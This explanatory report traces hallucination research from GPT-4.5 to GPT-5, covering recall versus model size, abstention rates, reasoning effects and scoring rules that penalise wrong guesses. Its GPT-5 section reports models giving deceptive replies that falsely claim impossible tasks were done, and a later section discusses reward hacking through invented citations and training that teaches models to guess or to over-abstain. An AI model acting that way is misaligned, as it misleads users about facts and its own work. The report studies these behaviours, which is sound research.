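All this evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed these figures for GPT-4.1 either. GPT-4.1 mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4.1, given its name and that it is one-fifth the price, but nobody outside OpenAI can plot its models' scores against their size.

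"Scale" also covers several changes that OpenAI made at once. The system card says that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times, so OpenAI did more than train an old design for longer. The training data included material from commercial partners and datasets that OpenAI built itself. If those contained more reference works, a model of GPT-4o's size might also have learned more from them. This is plausible because Smith and colleagues found that models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in recall by as much as 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in size raised recall by about the same amount in three of the four model families they studied.

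OpenAI also changed post-training, developing new techniques to train a large model with data derived from smaller ones. It said these techniques improved conversation and the grasp of nuance, but didn't claim they improved factual accuracy. Post-training might still have made stored facts easier to retrieve.

The SimpleQA questions may have favoured GPT-4.5. They were filtered to keep only those that earlier OpenAI models had missed, which lowers GPT-4o's score more than that of a newly pretrained model. The questions and answers had also been public for four months, so some might have been in GPT-4.5's training data. Neither effect is likely to explain most of the gain. Anthropic's models were not used to select the questions and still scored below GPT-4o in 2024, and GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was even larger on PersonQA, which OpenAI has never published.

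To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train a smaller model on GPT-4.5's data with the same methods and compare the two. It has not released such a model.

### Studies of model size and recall

Researchers can make that comparison with open models, at a much smaller scale. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models, including Pythia, on six kinds of fact. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% with 160 million parameters to 53% with 12 billion. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right when asked who wrote particular books, but models half that size correctly named at least 85% of capitals and official languages. Smaller models could recall common facts, while less common ones needed a larger model, as the interference account predicts.

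*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) addresses the objection about data. With a fixed budget of computing power, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. The researchers trained models from scratch to find the best size for each skill, varying how much of the training text was relevant to it. When that share was the same for both skills, the best model for knowledge questions had more parameters than the best model for programming. Adding more relevant text widened the difference, because there was more to store. These runs used a tiny fraction of the computing power behind a commercial model, so they support the direction of the effect but don't show how much of GPT-4.5's gain came from size.

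Li covers a far wider range, with 1,400 questions and 93 open-weight models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it rose by about two points a month. Training choices do affect recall, as Smith and colleagues found, but newer ones have not been consistently better. This makes it less likely that improved methods alone explain GPT-4.5's 24-point gain.

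The close fit in Li's study is partly a result of how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing capability, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removed many of the cases in which size did not help. Li's check on SimpleQA is better evidence, because SimpleQA's questions were not selected this way. Among ten open-weight models with published scores, size explained 90% of the variation in accuracy, and scores at a given size barely changed over time. However, ten models is a small sample, and developers chose which scores to publish.

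The method isn't good enough to infer GPT-4.5's size from its score. Li, posting online as bojieli, listed estimates for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranging from 9 trillion to 163 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rules and the questions included. Li conceded that the test could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

Smith and colleagues tested models on academic references instead of quiz questions. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas, and told them to give only the list. The models nearly always complied, so the results reflect recall much more than willingness to answer. A verification service then checked each reference against public catalogues. Smith co-founded the service, but when Smith's co-authors checked it, they found that it never passed an invented reference as real.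 Meta's Llama produced fully correct references 30% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 405 billion. The larger model also recalled more obscure work. The median paper it recalled correctly had 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller one.

For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to 16 models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

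*P* is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the fitted values), *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that multiplying the number of parameters by ten helps as much as multiplying the number of works by roughly 1,600. Together, the two factors explain 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since larger models often also have better training data.

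*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall when asked directly. In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger size mainly improved storage. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts never stored from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of errors. No such breakdown exists for GPT-4.5, so some of its extra correct answers may be facts that GPT-4o had also stored but failed to recall.

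Together, these studies indicate that scale is the most likely main cause of GPT-4.5's gain. They do not show how much of the gain came from more parameters and how much from more or better text.

### The cost of the extra facts

The curve that Smith and colleagues fitted also shows that making models larger is an inefficient way to add rare facts. The largest model they tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, and recommend letting models look up facts this rare.

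In its launch post, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and expensive to run, and said it had not decided whether to keep offering the model to outside developers through its API. When it released GPT-4.1 in April, OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on July 14, 2025, because GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many important abilities, cost much less, and responded faster.

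GPT-4.1 was worse than GPT-4.5 at recalling facts from memory, answering 21 fewer of every 100 SimpleQA questions correctly. If it guessed as readily there as on Li's questions, it answered nearly all of those 21 wrongly rather than declining to answer. GPT-4.5's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether larger pretraining adds facts. OpenAI judged that developers would accept a model that knew less if it was cheaper and better at programming, and those who needed obscure facts could connect it to a search engine.

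### Knowing more without guessing less

GPT-4.5's error rate fell because it knew more of the answers, not because it had become more cautious. The AA hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a correct one. Calculated from the SimpleQA results, this rate is about 99% for GPT-4.5 and 98% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4.5 still almost always gave a wrong answer when it did not know the right one.

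On PersonQA, GPT-4.5 was more likely than GPT-4o or o1 to guess when it didn't know the answer. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 86% instead of declining, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 44% for o1. The questions GPT-4.5 missed were probably harder on average, since it had answered so many of the others correctly, and a model that judged its own limits well should have declined more of them. OpenAI did not report how confident GPT-4.5 was in these answers, so it is unclear from the results whether the model couldn't tell when it was uncertain or could tell and guessed anyway.

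Among open-weight models, too, greater knowledge did not reliably bring greater caution. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but AA hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

Small models can also learn to decline to answer. Li measured rates of 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, on the questions where GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had rates of 98–99%.

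## April to August 2025: OpenAI's reasoning models, from o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI released its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, seven weeks after GPT-4.5. On PersonQA, the company's private test of questions about public figures, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, mainly because it declined to answer less often. It also gave more right answers. GPT-5 followed in August. On SimpleQA, its mini version gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, mainly because it declined to answer more often. It also gave slightly fewer right answers.

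### PersonQA and the rise from o1 to o3

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes PersonQA in one sentence, as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures how accurate a model's attempted answers are. The card doesn't include sample questions or state how many questions the set contains. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, could find no further details and doubted that the PersonQA result justified dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more.

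The card does confirm the figures behind those headlines: 33% wrong answers for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. The table again lists these as shares of all questions.

| Model | PersonQA correct | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
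| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims than o1, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The PersonQA figures are consistent with this: per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o1 had presumably declined the questions it found hardest, so o3 could have reached these totals without doing any worse on the questions that o1 answered. On SimpleQA, o1 had declined only 9% of the questions, so o3 had fewer extra questions to attempt. The pattern also holds if OpenAI's PersonQA rate is a share of attempts rather than of all questions, in which case o1 declined 44% of the questions and o3 12%.

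This doesn't explain why o3 attempted an answer so much more often. OpenAI said finding the cause would take more research.

OpenAI said o4-mini hallucinated more because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. That explains only about a third of the gap between o4-mini and o1. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 32 more wrong answers than o1, made up of 11 fewer right answers and 21 fewer abstentions. If o4-mini had declined as often as o1 and still got as many right as it did, it would have got 27% wrong rather than 48%.

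The doubling of the error rate from o1 to o3 also depends on which o1 figures one uses, because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. OpenAI's February figures for o1 were 55% right and 20% wrong. Compared with those, o3 gave 13 more wrong answers per hundred and only four more right ones. The error rate then less than doubles, but o3 gains fewer right answers for each extra wrong one than it does with the figures that show a doubling.

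In August, OpenAI (2025) described more fully how it tests facts about people, in a report on an exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI's "Person Hallucinations Test" takes people from Wikidata, a public database, and puts their names into templates such as a request for a short biography. It checks details such as birth dates, spouses and doctoral advisers, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if any detail is wrong. OpenAI did not say whether this is a form of PersonQA. The results suggest that the two tests differ or that the models had changed. GPT-4o did best of all the models on the new test, ahead of o3, but in February it had got 52% of PersonQA wrong.

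In the August report, OpenAI also offered a possible explanation for the SimpleQA results, which it did not test. It had optimized its models on the assumption that they could browse the web, so they may struggle on tests without browsing. This is plausible, since a model that can look up an unfamiliar name has less need to learn when to admit ignorance. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a little indirect support. It found that the written reasoning of Google's models often included plans to search even though search was switched off.

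### GPT-5 on SimpleQA

GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The reasoning model also has mini and nano versions. The card gives accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA without web access, and the other columns are calculated from these rates.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of attempts | Net score |
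|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | +8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | −20 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | −8 |

o3 and o4-mini score four or five points higher here than they did in April, again because OpenAI had rerun them in newer versions. Setting gpt-5-thinking against the April figure for o3 would nearly double the apparent improvement, from six points to 11.

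o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are the clearest pair in the table. They know about the same amount, to judge by the 24% and 22% they got right. But o4-mini answered practically everything, and its successor declined 52% of the questions. Wrong answers fell by 49 per hundred and right answers by only two.

That is much better than declining at random. If o4-mini had skipped 51 more questions per hundred, regardless of whether its answers were right, it would have lost about 12 right answers and 39 wrong ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini must have had some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong, which the calibration results for GPT-4 and o1-preview had suggested was possible. The comparison uses totals from two separately trained models, and the newer one may have learned some facts that o4-mini had not. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong even so, and its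 net score of −4 is slightly worse than it would have earned by declining every question.

The full-size model changed far less. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, correct answers rose by one percentage point and abstentions by five, so the error rate fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI called this a slight improvement. gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 89% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 33% for the mini version.

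GPT-5 declined to answer much more often when instructed to. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told it to answer only when it was sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". On 800 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions, with reasoning effort set to low, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong. That is 14 fewer right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than in OpenAI's figures, which raises the net score (right minus wrong) from +15 to +26.5. The effort setting probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the small gain in OpenAI's table seems to come more from the model's default tendency to answer than from any inability to detect when it was unsure.

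The same instruction made GPT-5 mini, the name under which outside developers use gpt-5-thinking-mini, refuse more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues simply asked it to answer. It got 22.1% right, as in OpenAI's test, but 40.6% wrong, compared with 26% in OpenAI's test. GPT-5 mini therefore often declined without being told to, but less often than in OpenAI's test. The system card doesn't give the prompt or the effort setting behind its figures, and either could explain the gap.

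### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5's training

OpenAI says one of its main aims in training GPT-5 was to reduce factual hallucinations. ChatGPT browses the web by default, but many requests from outside developers' software don't use browsing. OpenAI therefore trained the models both to browse well and to make fewer false claims when relying on memory. The system card doesn't describe the training method, data or rewards used to reduce false claims from memory.

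The card is more specific about a related problem, in which a model falsely claims to have done something it could not do. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for good results, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were programming tasks with no network access, and in others OpenAI disabled the search tool or removed an image that the user's question referred to. The card says this was needed because models can learn to be overconfident in training, where a successful attempt earns a high reward even if the model's reasoning was very uncertain.

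Deceptive replies fell sharply on tasks close to the training. On a test about charts with the images removed, o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%. But on AbstentionBench, a public test of questions that have no proper answer, the share the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. Learning to admit that a picture is missing apparently did not carry over fully to recognizing an unanswerable question. The card does not indicate that OpenAI used these rewards for ordinary factual questions, so they may have had little to do with the change in GPT-5 mini.

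OpenAI says it focused especially on long, open-ended answers. To measure errors in these, it had o3 list every factual claim in a reply and then check the claims in batches of ten with a web browser. With browsing turned off for the models being tested, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The drop on SimpleQA, from 46% to 40%, was much smaller. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date without anyone noticing, which it can't do when a SimpleQA question is only about that date.

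### Whether reasoning raises or lowers errors

OpenAI's releases don't settle whether reasoning improves or harms factual accuracy, because errors rose with o3 and fell with GPT-5. Later experiments show fairly clearly that reasoning before answering usually helps models recall more facts, but that longer reasoning adds little. Reasoning can either increase or decrease wrong answers, because it also changes how often a model attempts an answer instead of declining.

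Some models let users turn reasoning off or nearly off, so researchers can test the same stored knowledge with and without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues did this on SimpleQA.

| Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% |
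| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5 is the only model that attempted more questions and still got fewer wrong, so the drop in errors must have come from better recall. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, cut its errors by more than half only by declining more questions. Gemini and Claude recalled more and also guessed more. The Claude comparison is the weakest, because its prompts differed between the two modes.

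*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* helps explain why recall improves. The study gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it. It then tested recall of the fact in four ways without the passage. For example, a model may know that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not reliably recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the share stored is probably lower for more specialized material.

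Gekhman and colleagues investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. In their first experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because each extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers. The gain peaked at about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and was always smaller than the gain from real reasoning.

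The rest of the gain came from the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right. Recalling related facts seems to help the model recall the one it needs. But when Gekhman and colleagues checked every recalled fact with a search tool, they found that reasoning containing a false one was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a simulation, favouring attempts whose facts were all true improved accuracy, so the link is not merely due to hard questions causing errors in both the recalled facts and the answer.

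Zhao and colleagues varied the length of thinking in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. Going from low to high effort raised errors on SimpleQA by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions that it had declined at low effort. In one case, its reasoning started with a guess that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added made-up supporting details, and ended by expressing fairly high confidence in the year, which was wrong. Errors fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but 93% of the errors that disappeared had turned into abstentions.

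This resembles the change from o1 to o3 and is the best outside evidence for OpenAI's account of that change. The evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues did not test o3, and o4-mini showed no consistent trend.

They also proved a limit on what thinking can do. Let *A* be the right answer to a question *c*, *p̂* the trained model and *R̂* its final reply. Without a search tool, the reply can draw only on the model, so it can't carry more information about the answer than the model already holds. If the answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates, it follows that

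Pr[*R̂* ≠ *A* | *c*] ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*

where *I* measures how much the model reveals about the answer. Suppose the question is on which of 365 days someone was born, and the model never saw the date in training. Then *I* is zero, and the model will fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. The formula counts an abstention as a failure, so it leaves open how many of the failures are false dates.

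Training a model to reason is a bigger change than switching reasoning on, and the evidence on how it affects factual accuracy conflicts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest available ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, up from 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Its developer had trained it first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The three other models trained with both steps also gained slightly, but most models trained with only one lost accuracy. For instance, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output fell from 21.9% to 16.9%. Yao and colleagues reported only accuracy, so a lower score could mean more abstentions or unfinished replies rather than more false answers.

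*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found the opposite, that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates far more than DeepSeek-V3. But its tests included TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and a task of judging between two proposed answers. Neither measures recall of obscure facts, so the two results may both be right. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), says the evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more is growing, but that researchers still dispute whether this holds for models with full post-training.

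Reinforcement learning could also make a model less willing to decline, if the training rewards correct solutions but not admitting that it has none. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training could cut refusals on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Training that rewards only correct solutions is a plausible cause of o3's behaviour, though a missing number in a maths problem is easier to spot than a gap in memory. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for answering "I don't know". Raising or lowering that reward shifted the balance between right and wrong answers, and a moderate setting cut errors substantially without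 a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. A reward of this kind could produce a change like the one from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, but OpenAI has not said whether it used one.

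## September 2025: the argument that tests reward guessing

A month after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published a mathematical account of why language models give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. In it, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could teach a model to decline in those cases, but developers judge models by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so models score higher by guessing.

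The first half of the argument is a theorem. The second half combines simple arithmetic with a claim about how AI companies choose their models, and there is much less evidence for that claim.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. To make this exact, the 2025 paper sets up a sorting task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples come from the training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Since a language model assigns a probability to every text, it can do the sorting: it accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. For any model,

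err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv is the share of examples it sorts wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training text that those texts make up.

The proof covers both kinds of sorting error. If the model accepts a false text, it also produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the sorting task. If the model rejects a true text, it has given that text very little probability. But a calibrated model gives the rejected texts as a group about the right total probability, so most of the probability missing from the true texts must go to false ones in the group.

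A birthday that never appears in the training text is the extreme case. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text nearly always answers such questions with a date, the model can tell the right date from the wrong ones no better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half. The second term is only 2/364, so a calibrated model will get nearly every such birthday wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv is small and the bound is consistent with almost perfect spelling.

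A second theorem estimates how common the unknown facts are. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. Facts that appear once in the training text therefore indicate how many facts the model never saw. If they make up 20% of the birthday examples, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the minimum error rate is then about 19% with a billion examples but less than 8% with a million.

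These percentages apply to questions as they occur in the training text, where famous people come up most. They don't predict scores on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and it gives only a minimum error rate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), describes a case that the theorem does not explain. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, so the minimum error rate for references to them should be low, yet models have often invented references. The paper suggests that this is probably because a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database would.

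Chatbots undergo post-training, after which the inequality still holds but δ can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Poor calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate, and it still gave many wrong answers.

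Some researchers think no training can solve hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) treats it as a consequence of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and cites a proof that no language model can learn every computable function. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) infers that, if the proof is right, developers can manage hallucination but not eliminate it. This seems too pessimistic for short factual questions, because even though no model can know every answer, it can decline to answer when it doesn't know.

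### What a wrong answer should cost

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday. The 2025 paper looked at ten influential tests, including the science exam GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some false claims.

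The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An attempt then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the average number of points for an attempt at four levels of certainty.

| Target *t* | Deduction | 40% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
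|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so this scoring rule is the same as the net score. A model that is 60% sure should answer. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so even a model that is 80% sure should decline.

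The F-score, whose loophole Wei and colleagues pointed out, sets no fixed confidence target. A guess raises the expected score once its chance of being right passes half the current F-score, so even a model with an F-score of 80% faces an effective target of only 40%. Worse models can therefore gain from wilder guesses, and even the best model never needs more than 50% confidence for a guess to help. Nearly hopeless guesses still lower the score. By the figures in GPT-5's system card, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but a lower F-score, because so few of its extra guesses were right.

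Deducting points for wrong answers is an old practice, used in some school exams. The newer proposal is to state the deduction in each question, and to do so in the main tests of programming, science and mathematics instead of in separate hallucination tests. If the deduction is not stated, a high one favors models that rarely guess and a low one favors models that often do. Stating it means the same model can score well in either case by adjusting how often it answers.

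### A trial on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the result without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, deduction stated |
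|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | +43 → +52 | +46 → +55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | +5 → +28 | +18 → +30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | +2 → +21 | +22 → +26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | +7 → +14 | +14 → +17 |

The safeguard raised every net score but lowered every model's accuracy on the ordinary test, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt told the models to guess, the safeguard could not abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced it with one that picks the better of the two answers. The replacement raised accuracy slightly, but that is limited evidence for the original safeguard.

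Without any safeguard, telling the four models about the one-point deduction raised each one's net score by 3 to 20 points. The models abstained more as the stated deduction rose, but not enough. With deductions of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions. When told to guess, it got nine more right per hundred questions, so roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld were correct. Declining was the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

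When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, nearly as high as o4-mini's.

### Whether test scores shape training

The trial shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that this is why models guess. OpenAI says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers end up with models that guess because they use accuracy to choose between training methods and versions of a model, choices that outsiders can't observe.

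There is some reason to doubt this argument, because developers can evidently resist any pressure the tests may create. In 2024 they all faced much the same popular tests, yet GPT-4o declined to answer 1% of SimpleQA questions and Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75%. OpenAI also released GPT-5 mini although its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly below o4-mini's.

Rewards used in training have a much clearer effect. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained on short factual questions with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Its accuracy improved, and it stopped abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, the small model Granite almost never declined medical multiple-choice questions when abstaining lost half a point, and declined all of them when abstaining earned 0.3 points. The same method failed on open-ended questions because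 the models answered "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If every attempt at a hard question is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions always score higher. *KARL* calls the result an "abstention trap", in which the model learns to decline before it has learned to find the right answers.

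Another possible cause is that people like confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward models that score a model's replies in post-training can favour confidence and detail over accuracy. Xing, a university lecturer, argues that users want a confident answer to any question and would soon abandon a chatbot that often declined. Velldal, a researcher interviewed in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, replies that people want clear answers only if they are right, though he agrees that an overcautious model would be of little use. If preferences matter more than leaderboards, rescoring the tests will achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

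Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of such incentives in twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, but it was not. The models may simply have learned to comply when a prompt asked for sources. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

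### Whether models can apply a confidence target

A scoring rule gives a model a reason to decline, but it doesn't tell the model how likely it is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about its own rule. There is good evidence that models hold some of this information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. It compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline, just before the first word of each reply. This comparison separated the two kinds of question fairly well, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small program that read the relevant parts of the network made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. The result may not carry over fully to SimpleQA,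 because missing information may be easier to detect than a wrong date in memory.

Small models can be prompted to abstain, but they seem to lack the separate skill of using a stated target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention should have risen when the target was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, but it fell by 0.8 points.

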